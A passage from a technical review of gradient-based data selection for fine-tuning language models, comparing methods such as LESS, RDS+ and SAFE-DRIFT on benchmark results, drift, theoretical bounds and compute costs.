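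To estimate entanglement on real data, Jung and colleagues split each gradient into a part in the sensitive directions and a part in the other directions they keep. They count a candidate as entangled if both parts align with the target gradient. This test uses only the signs of the two alignments, so it doesn't measure how much drift a candidate would cause.

### Results in four settings

The main experiments fine-tuned versions of OLMo-2-7B with LoRA in four settings.

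| Setting | Pool | Target | Reference | Share selected | Entangled candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 20,000 programming instructions | HumanEval programming problems | StereoSet, on stereotypes | 15% | 31% |
| Medicine | 2,000 medical exam questions | MedQA exam questions | BBQ, on social bias, and TruthfulQA | 25% | 77% |
| Emotional support | 5,000 empathetic dialogues | ESConv support conversations | GSM8K mathematics problems | 10% | 8% |
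| Instructions | 100,000 FLAN instructions | IFEval formatting constraints | MMLU | 5% | 26% |

The comparison methods included DSIR, which matches the wording of the target examples, and Prismatic Synthesis, which selects examples with varied gradients. The next table shows the change in each score from the original model, in points, averaged over three seeds. Higher is better except for StereoSet, where the aim is no change.

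| Setting and test | Random | DSIR | LESS | Prismatic | SAFE-DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code: HumanEval (target) | 13.6 | 12.2 | 11.6 | 11.8 | 13.2 |
| Code: StereoSet | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Medicine: MedQA (target) | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Medicine: TruthfulQA | −6.9 | −8.3 | −6.2 | −8.0 | −3.8 |
| Medicine: BBQ | −2.6 | −0.4 | 1.4 | −7.1 | 0.7 |
| Support: ESConv (target) | 4.7 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
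| Support: GSM8K | 6.4 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Instructions: IFEval (target) | 3.5 | −0.4 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Instructions: MMLU | −0.8 | −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The trade-off is clearest in the medical setting, which has the most entanglement. SAFE-DRIFT had the smallest gain on MedQA, less than half that of random selection, and the smallest loss on TruthfulQA. In the emotional support setting, which has little entanglement, every method improved the mathematics score, so there was no loss to prevent. Some of the other differences are very small. The MMLU test had 200 questions, so a half-point difference is one question. The StereoSet changes varied between seeds by 0.5 to 0.7 points.

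Random selection beat LESS on the target in three of the four settings, though on IFEval the gap was within the spread between seeds. This may be due more to the version of LESS tested than to a weakness of target alignment in general. Jung and colleagues gave every gradient method the same compressed gradients to keep the comparison even. Their compression puts the reference directions first and can discard directions that matter only for the target.

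It is also uncertain whether SAFE-DRIFT does worse than random selection on MedQA. In a later comparison of reference sets, one run again used BBQ and TruthfulQA, and SAFE-DRIFT gained 9.0 points on MedQA, compared with 6.3 for random selection. The BBQ score rose by 8.5 points with SAFE-DRIFT and fell by 4.9 with random selection, but the TruthfulQA score fell by more than ten points with both.

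Lower predicted drift did not always mean lower actual drift. Jung and colleagues repeated the code experiment with five models, and SAFE-DRIFT had the lowest predicted drift for all of them. However, it had the lowest measured KL divergence on held-out reference data for only two, once in a tie. For OLMo-2-7B, SAFE-DRIFT's predicted drift was about a twentieth of that for LESS, but its measured KL was 0.0127, compared with 0.0098 for LESS and 0.0106 for random selection. The prediction was more reliable for comparing different settings of SAFE-DRIFT, where its rank correlation with the measured KL was 0.97 in the medical experiment and 0.67 in the emotional support experiment.

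### Replay and KL penalties

A developer can also protect other behaviour during training. *Replay* mixes data such as general text or reference examples into the training set. A *KL penalty* adds the fine-tuned model's divergence from the original model to the training loss. SAFE-DRIFT uses the reference set only to select data.

In the code setting, Jung and colleagues added replay to the other selection methods, with reference examples making up 10 or 20 per cent of the data. Replay worked badly. With 10 per cent replay, LESS gained only 2.2 points on HumanEval, and its measured KL was 0.0152, higher than its KL without replay in the five-model comparison.

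Other research suggests that this was an unfavourable test of replay. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a hardware description language while replaying general text from another model's training data. Training the model to predict this text made it forget more than ordinary fine-tuning did, possibly because the model had to learn a new kind of text. The StereoSet sentences may have had a similar effect in the code setting. In the Llama experiment, a KL penalty on the replayed text almost eliminated forgetting. Replay also does not have to reduce target performance. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replaying general data improved an eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy by up to 4.5 per cent on web navigation and by 2 per cent on questions in Basque.

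KL penalties did better than SAFE-DRIFT at limiting drift in the medical setting. The table shows the changes in points and the measured KL.

| Method | MedQA | Reference tests | Measured KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-DRIFT | 3.4 | −3.5 | 4.00 |
| LESS with KL penalty | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.97 |
| Prismatic with KL penalty | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.53 |

With a penalty, Prismatic selection scored 0.4 points lower on MedQA than without one, a difference well within the spread between seeds, and had less than half the drift. In the emotional support setting, selection without a penalty did best on the validation data.

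Methods that protect existing behaviour during training can also be combined. In Riemer and colleagues' experiments, replaying one web text per training example reduced the drop in general test scores from 15.4 points to 5.4. A weak KL penalty reduced it to 8.4, and the two together reduced it to 2.8, with no loss of performance on the new task. A developer could add either method to training on data selected by SAFE-DRIFT, but Jung and colleagues did not test this. Zhang, Wu and Du (2026), in *NADS*, apply data selection to the protective examples instead. They fine-tune a trial model, find synthetic examples on which its predictions have moved away from the original model's, and use a varied selection of these to preserve the original behaviour in the final run.

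### Limits of the drift measure

KL divergence measures how much a model's behaviour changes, including changes that do no harm, and findings differ on how well it predicts lost ability. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that KL on the new task reliably predicts forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and lost performance on other tasks. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was sometimes negative, although each estimate came from only six models. In the emotional support setting, SAFE-DRIFT had a higher measured KL than the methods in the penalty comparison, yet its reference scores improved the most.

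Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the reference set must cover everything the developer wants to preserve, because their method doesn't measure drift on other prompts. Protection can sometimes extend beyond the reference set. In the comparison of reference sets, BBQ scores rose even when BBQ was left out. But Jung and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer can't count on this for an ability that uses different parameters.

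The analysis also describes only a small step from the original model. Jung and colleagues consider this approximation reasonable for supervised fine-tuning but doubtful for reinforcement learning, where the parameters may move further. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that it can fail in supervised fine-tuning too. They prove that even if training starts almost perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety, the curvature of the training loss can bend its path into them. Under their assumptions, the resulting harm grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time early in the run. A Fisher estimate from the original model would not predict this bending.

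In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used similarity to the gradients of unsafe examples to identify ordinary-looking data that weakens safety training. However, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can weaken safety training to a comparable degree even when no examples have gradients that conflict with it, so removing such examples is not enough to prevent the damage.

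## Does a closer gradient match produce a better model?

Gradient-based selection improves a model only if closer gradients lead to a lower loss on the target examples and a lower loss leads to better answers on the task. The first-order estimate predicts only the loss, and only for small changes to the model's weights. Experiments have repeatedly confirmed this prediction, but the effect on benchmark scores is much less consistent.

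### The original LESS results

Xia and colleagues reported benchmark scores, not losses, as their main result. They trained each of three models separately on the whole pool of 270,000 examples, a random 5 per cent of it, and the 5 per cent with the highest LESS scores. For Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, they also tried a subset chosen using Llama-2-7B's gradients.

| Model and test | Whole pool | Random 5% | LESS 5% | LESS 5%, chosen with Llama-2-7B |
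|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 51.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | – |
| Llama-2-7B, TyDiQA | 54.0 | 52.7 | 56.2 | – |
| Llama-2-7B, BBH | 43.2 | 38.9 | 41.5 | – |
| Llama-2-13B, MMLU | 54.5 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, TyDiQA | 54.3 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 57.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, BBH | 50.8 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 49.9 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 60.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| Mistral-7B, TyDiQA | 57.7 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 61.7 |
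| Mistral-7B, BBH | 53.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine rows, by 2.5 points on average, and beat training on the whole pool in five. The method became well known for the finding that 5 per cent of the data can do better than all of it. But three of the five wins over the whole pool came from Mistral-7B, and with that model a random 5 per cent also beat the whole pool on BBH, so some of the gain there came from training on less data, whichever examples were chosen.

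The methods in the same paper that need less compute did badly. BM25, which compares words, beat random selection by at most 1.1 points, and a method based on hidden states was worse than random on all three tests. That method used only the last token's hidden state, which turned out to be a weak way to select data by hidden states.

Xia and colleagues also warned that a lower loss does not always mean higher accuracy after instruction tuning. The loss measures how well the model predicts each token of a reference response, while many tests require the model to write a long answer.

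### Ten distance bands

Nayak and colleagues tested the two steps separately. Their pool was about 198,000 examples from the Tulu V2 instruction collection. They used five target tasks: TyDiQA, BBH, the GSM8K word problems, the Codex programming problems and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The target sets had 8 to 81 examples each.

They compared three ways of turning an example into a vector: the projected gradients of LESS; RDS+, which averages the hidden states of the model to be trained, with more weight on later tokens; and the output of a small, separate text-embedding model. For each kind of vector, they sorted the pool by cosine distance to the target examples, cut it into ten bands of nearly 20,000 examples each, and trained Llama-2-7B on the closest 500 in each band.

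With LESS gradients, the loss on the target examples rose with distance on all five tasks, and the closest band always gave the lowest loss. With the other two kinds of vector, hidden states and text embeddings, distance hardly predicted the loss. The farthest band gave the lowest loss on BBH with hidden states and on MMLU-Pro with text embeddings. Zhang and colleagues used the same design in their ten-bin test, described earlier, and got the same result for LESS and RDS+.

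This is good evidence for the first step, but the conditions were favourable. With 500 examples, batches of 128 and two epochs, each model took only about eight training steps, so it stayed within the range where a first-order estimate should work. Nayak and colleagues also measured the loss on the same target examples they had used to sort the pool. For GSM8K there were only eight of these, so a lower loss may partly reflect the particular wording of those solutions. Their distance compares individual examples, so the experiment does not show how the matching error of a whole subset relates to the loss.

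Benchmark scores followed distance less closely. With LESS gradients, closer bands gave clearly better scores on four of the five tasks. But in the closest band, examples chosen by text embeddings gave better scores than those chosen by LESS on four tasks, despite a much higher loss on the target examples.

Nayak and colleagues then divided the closest band into ten narrower ones. LESS distance still predicted the loss, but the ten models had similar benchmark scores. The gradients could therefore separate relevant data from irrelevant data and rank the relevant data by its effect on the loss, but that ranking made little difference to the model's answers.

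When the main experiment was repeated with Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B-Base and Olmo-3-7B, LESS distance predicted the loss for all four models. It predicted BBH and Codex scores less well for SmolLM3 and Qwen3, which had much longer pre-training for their size. LESS distance again predicted the loss strongly with a newer pool of 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct. It predicted benchmark scores better than the other vectors did, but less consistently than it predicted the loss.

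### Matching target examples one by one

Once each candidate has a cosine with each target example, the developer still needs a rule for choosing k candidates. Nayak and colleagues compared five such rules. None of them averages the target gradients first, as gradient matching does. Suppose there are two target examples and four candidates, with these cosines:

| Candidate | Cosine with target 1 | Cosine with target 2 |
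|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| R | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| S | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With a budget of two, the LESS rule ranks candidates by their highest cosine and selects P and Q, so no candidate is selected for target 2. The round-robin rule selects a candidate for each target example in turn, so it picks P for target 1 and R for target 2.

The other three rules come from *optimal transport*, the problem of moving mass from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Here each target example has the same amount of mass to send to the candidates, and the cost of sending a unit is the distance between the target example and the candidate that receives it. The developer adds up the mass each candidate receives and keeps the k candidates with the most.

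The nearest-neighbour version spreads each target example's mass equally over its K nearest candidates, whereas minimising total distance alone would send all of it to the nearest one. With K = 3, a third of target 1's mass goes to each of P, Q and R, and a third of target 2's goes to each of R, S and P. P and R receive the most, so the rule selects them. A refinement gives less mass to candidates in crowded regions, so that near-duplicates don't all get a full share.

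Nayak and colleagues added a rule based on *unbalanced* optimal transport, which does not fix how much mass each candidate must receive. It chooses the amounts π_ij that minimise

Σ_ij C_ij π_ij + ε Σ_ij π_ij log π_ij + a small penalty for uneven deliveries

where C_ij is half the cosine distance between target i and candidate j. The middle term rewards spreading the mass out. The penalty has a weight of 0.0001, a hundredth of ε = 0.01, so it has almost no effect. Without it, the problem splits into one problem per target example, and setting the derivative to zero gives

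π_ij ∝ exp(−C_ij / ε)

A candidate whose cosine is 0.02 higher than another's then gets e times the share, or about 2.7 times. For target 1, 73 per cent of the mass goes to P and 27 per cent to Q, while for target 2, 98 per cent goes to R. The rule selects R and P.

The main advantage of both round-robin and the transport rules over the LESS rule is therefore that a target example whose best matches have low cosines still gets its share of the subset. Only the version that corrects for crowding discourages redundancy. If Q were an exact copy of P, unbalanced transport would give both the same mass.

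### Results at budgets from 500 to 10,000

Nayak and colleagues first used round-robin selection throughout and varied the vectors, with budgets of 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 examples. LESS gradients gave the lowest loss on the target examples for every task. Hidden states and text embeddings sometimes gave a higher loss than random selection at the larger budgets. In some cases the loss rose as the budget grew, as one would expect if the added examples were less relevant.

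LESS also had the best benchmark scores on TyDiQA, BBH and MMLU-Pro. RDS+ was best on GSM8K, and random selection did about as well as any other method on Codex at the larger budgets. The MMLU-Pro result did not hold up when Zhang and colleagues retrained the models and tested them again with five worked examples in the prompt. They had found that many of the fine-tuned models didn't give their answers in the format the test expected, so the original scores depended mainly on format. In the new test, at budgets of 5,000 and 10,000, LESS, RDS+, random selection and their own method came within 1.3 points of one another for every model.

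The next table gives scores for Llama-2-7B at two budgets. Zhang and colleagues took most of these scores from runs that Nayak and colleagues released, and the MMLU-Pro scores are from the new test.

| Test | LESS, 1,000 | RDS+, 1,000 | Random, 1,000 | LESS, 10,000 | RDS+, 10,000 | Random, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDiQA | 54.6 | 46.2 | 49.4 | 53.6 | 50.7 | 52.1 |
| BBH | 40.5 | 40.3 | 39.1 | 43.1 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
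| GSM8K | 19.2 | 22.2 | 15.0 | 22.6 | 24.2 | 17.3 |
| Codex | 25.0 | 27.7 | 26.4 | 26.6 | 29.7 | 30.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.2 | 19.6 | 16.3 | 21.0 | 20.7 | 20.7 |

The same data cover Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B-Base and Olmo-3-7B. These averages leave out GSM8K with Olmo, where the scores for random selection varied widely between seeds. LESS beat random selection by an average of 2.3 points with 1,000 examples, 0.9 with 5,000 and 0.8 with 10,000. Much of that advantage came from TyDiQA. On the other tests, it averaged 1.2 points with 1,000 examples and 0.4 with 5,000 and 10,000. LESS and RDS+ were within 0.4 points of each other on average with 5,000 and 10,000 examples, even though only the LESS distance predicts the loss.

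On every task, the RDS+ and text-embedding subsets contained longer examples than the LESS subsets. Nayak and colleagues suspect that this is one reason the other two methods catch up with LESS as the budget grows.

In a second comparison, Nayak and colleagues kept the LESS gradients and varied the selection rule. Unbalanced transport gave the lowest loss on three of the five tasks. Round-robin tended to give the best benchmark scores at small budgets, while unbalanced transport and the crowding-corrected neighbour rule tended to do so at large ones. The LESS rule lagged on three tasks. Nayak and colleagues suggest that it selects data suited to only some of the target examples, as in the example with P and Q. Part of later methods' advantage over LESS may therefore come from its selection rule rather than its gradients.

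These patterns partly carried over to other models. For example, round-robin was best on BBH with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B-Base. A test with all five targets at once gave results similar to those of the separate tests. The patterns did not hold on the Dolci pool, where no rule was consistently better at any budget. On that pool, RDS+ and text embeddings often equalled or beat LESS on BBH, Codex and GSM8K, and LESS kept its lead only on TyDiQA.

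Many papers on data selection also leave out the *zero-shot* baseline, the model's score before any fine-tuning. Nayak and colleagues included it and found that Qwen3-4B-Base scored higher on MMLU-Pro without fine-tuning than after fine-tuning on any of the selected subsets. They suggest that the model had nothing left to learn from the pool that would help on the test, or that test questions had leaked into its pre-training data. The format problem may also have contributed. When fine-tuning lowers the score, a method can beat random selection just by lowering it less.

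### Two Wasserstein bounds

Nayak and colleagues offer a theory of why closeness should help, based on the *Wasserstein distance* W₁. This is the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into another. They interpret all five rules as approximate ways to get a small W₁ between the selected subset and the target set.

This is a stricter aim than gradient matching. The distance between the average gradients of two sets is never larger than W₁ between them, so a subset with a small W₁ also has a small matching error, but a subset with a small matching error can have a large W₁. In the five-candidate example, suppose there is a single target example with gradient (1, 1). The pair with the smallest matching error is {B, C}, because B = (2.5, 0) and C = (0, 2) err in opposite directions and their errors mostly cancel in the average. With a single target, W₁ is the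 average distance from the pair's gradients to the target gradient, so errors cannot cancel. It is 1.61 for {B, C} and 0.96 for {C, D}, the pair with the smallest W₁.

Their first theorem bounds the loss on the test set T after training on subset S, with Q as the target set:

L_T(θ_S) ≤ W₁(S, Q) + W₁(Q, T) + L_S(θ_S) + sampling term + λ

θ_S denotes the parameters that minimise the loss on S. The proof applies a known result on transfer between datasets twice, from S to Q and from Q to T. The developer can reduce the first term directly by choosing a closer subset. The second term measures how badly the target examples represent the test, and does not depend on the subset. The third is large if the selected examples are noisy or contradict one another. The last, λ, is large if no model trained on a subset of the pool could do well on S, Q and T together, for example because the pool lacks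 examples of the necessary skills.

The theorem's assumptions fit language models poorly. The loss must be convex, bounded and symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, like the absolute difference between a prediction and a number, but the negative log-probability of a response is neither bounded nor symmetric. The target set must also contain at least a constant times δ^−(d+2) examples, where d is the dimension of the vectors and the bound holds with probability 1 − 2δ. With the 8,192 dimensions of the LESS features and δ = 0.1, this minimum has more than 8,000 digits. Even ignoring this condition, the sampling term for GSM8K, with its eight target examples, adds about 1.4 to the bound on the loss whichever subset the developer picks.

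The second theorem concerns the advantage over random selection. Let S* be the subset of B examples with the smallest W₁ to the target set, and let D be the pool. With high probability, the loss after training on B random examples exceeds the loss after training on S* by at most

C (c Δ B^(−1/d) + Δ √(log(1/δ)/(2B)) + W₁(D, Q) + W₁(S*, Q))

where Δ is the largest distance between two pool examples, c depends only on the dimension, and C depends on the loss. To derive it, Nayak and colleagues assume that the training loss is strongly convex, so that it has a single minimum. If two training sets are close in W₁, their minima must then be close too, and so must their test losses. It remains to bound the distance from the random subset to S*. By the triangle inequality, this is at most the distance from the random subset to the pool, plus that from the pool to the target set, plus that from the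 target set to S*. The first of these shrinks as the random subset grows.

Nayak and colleagues use this to explain why the benefit of selection fades at larger budgets, and on MMLU-Pro the gap in loss between LESS and random selection did shrink. But the bound explains little of that, because with d = 8,192, raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 reduces B^(−1/d) by only 0.04 per cent. They note that the gradients may vary in far fewer dimensions, which would make the term fall faster. However, the last two terms don't depend on the random subset, and the gap can stay the same even if its upper bound falls. A simpler explanation is that a larger budget has to include lower-ranked candidates, until the budget equals the pool and there is nothing left to choose.

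Both theorems also assume that training finds the exact minimum of the loss on the subset. A language model's loss is not convex in its parameters, and eight steps on 500 examples do not come near a minimum. The fine-tuned model therefore depends on the starting model and the path that training takes, and the bounds account for neither. The descent lemma describes fine-tuning better because it applies to individual steps and does not require convexity, but it too concerns only the loss.

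### Other comparisons

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced both RDS+ and the round-robin rule that Nayak and colleagues used. For each of seven tests, Ivison's team selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 and trained Llama-2-7B on them. RDS+ averaged 46.4 and LESS 44.2, while random selection averaged 40.9, or 42.2 when it drew equally from each source in the pool. LESS was the best method on TyDiQA and GSM8K but scored 12.2 points lower than RDS+ on the programming test, which accounts for most of the gap between their averages. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers had tuned RDS+ themselves.

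They then enlarged the pool to 5.8 million examples and again selected 10,000. The average for RDS+ rose to 50.5. Several other methods got worse, including one that used a large text-embedding model and one that compared the model's loss on a response with and without its instruction. They didn't run LESS on this pool because of the compute required, so the study doesn't show whether gradient-based selection would also improve with a larger pool.

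Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data. Its tasks include targeted fine-tuning. They concluded that no method was best throughout and that simple baselines could sometimes match or beat methods that estimate each example's influence. Random selection also beat LESS on the target task in three of the four settings in the SAFE-DRIFT experiments.

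Random selection also did well in studies of selection without a target set. *Chasing Random* (2024) found that strategies for choosing general instruction data were not consistently better than random sampling when the pool, budget or test changed. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compared random selection with five methods that rank examples by difficulty, and random selection often did best. Models trained on half of each dataset did about as well as models trained on all of it. These studies did not test gradient matching, but they show that random selection is a strong baseline when much of a pool is redundant and of decent quality. GradAlign's largest gains, by contrast, came from pools in which half the rewards were random or only 12 per cent of the problems were relevant.

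### Counting the compute for selection

Scoring an example by its gradient requires the same forward and backward pass as training on it. Scoring the whole pool at one checkpoint therefore takes about as much compute as training on it for one epoch. A comparison at equal numbers of selected examples doesn't count this scoring compute.

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, counted the compute used for selection as well as training. They trained more than 600 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, using random data or data selected by BM25, text embeddings, the model's loss, or LESS. LESS was consistently the best method when they counted only training compute, but at 7 and 13 billion parameters, BM25 and text embeddings gave better models for the same total compute. Selection with LESS took 8.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, nearly 190 times as many as selection with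 text embeddings.

LESS became worthwhile when a 7-billion-parameter model selected the data for a 70-billion-parameter one. From curves fitted to the smaller models, Yin and Rush estimate that the trained model must be about ten times as large as the selecting model for LESS to be worthwhile. The pool's gradients can also be reused for any number of target tasks. Xia and colleagues needed 54 hours on one A100 processor for the warm-up and the gradients, but less than a minute to select data for each task. Yin and Rush calculate that LESS matches the methods that need less compute when this initial computation is spread over ten tasks, and outperforms them when it is spread over twenty.

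Gradient features that take less compute have since changed these figures. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, extracting LESS features for Llama-2-7B takes as much compute as 3.2 epochs of training on the whole pool, while extracting output-layer gradients takes a third of an epoch. If the number of tasks needed falls in proportion and the output-layer gradients select equally good data, about two tasks would be enough instead of twenty. Their experiments suggest that the data is roughly as good, since batches selected with the two kinds of feature update the model in similar directions.

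For a single task, selection that takes a third of an epoch on the full dataset still uses more than three times as much compute as training, because two epochs on 10,000 selected examples take only a tenth of a full epoch. A developer could instead use the selection compute to train on 66,000 additional random examples. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of examples, so their results don't show which use of compute would give the better model.

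Selecting data with a much smaller model would take less compute than the final training. Nayak and colleagues computed LESS gradients with models of 135 to 160 million parameters and used them to select data for Llama-2-7B, which is about 50 times as large. Selection with either of two 135-million-parameter models matched or beat random selection on all five tasks. At the larger budgets, selection with small models also beat selection with Llama-2-7B's own gradients on three tasks. But selection with Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, was no better than random on several tasks. One of the two successful models was pre-trained on more than three times as much text as the other but wasn't reliably better, so it remains unclear how to choose a small model.

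Hidden-state features have improved too. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) describes a compressed version of them and uses it to select 70,000 to 100,000 examples from a pool of two million. Models trained on these examples scored on average about 1.4 points higher than models trained on RDS+ selections, and 0.6 to 0.7 points higher than models trained on the full pool.

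Selection is easiest to justify when the final training set is large, because scoring then takes a smaller share of the total compute. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ beat random selection by an average of two points, with less compute overall, when selecting hundreds of thousands to millions of examples. There is no comparable result for gradient-based selection at that scale.
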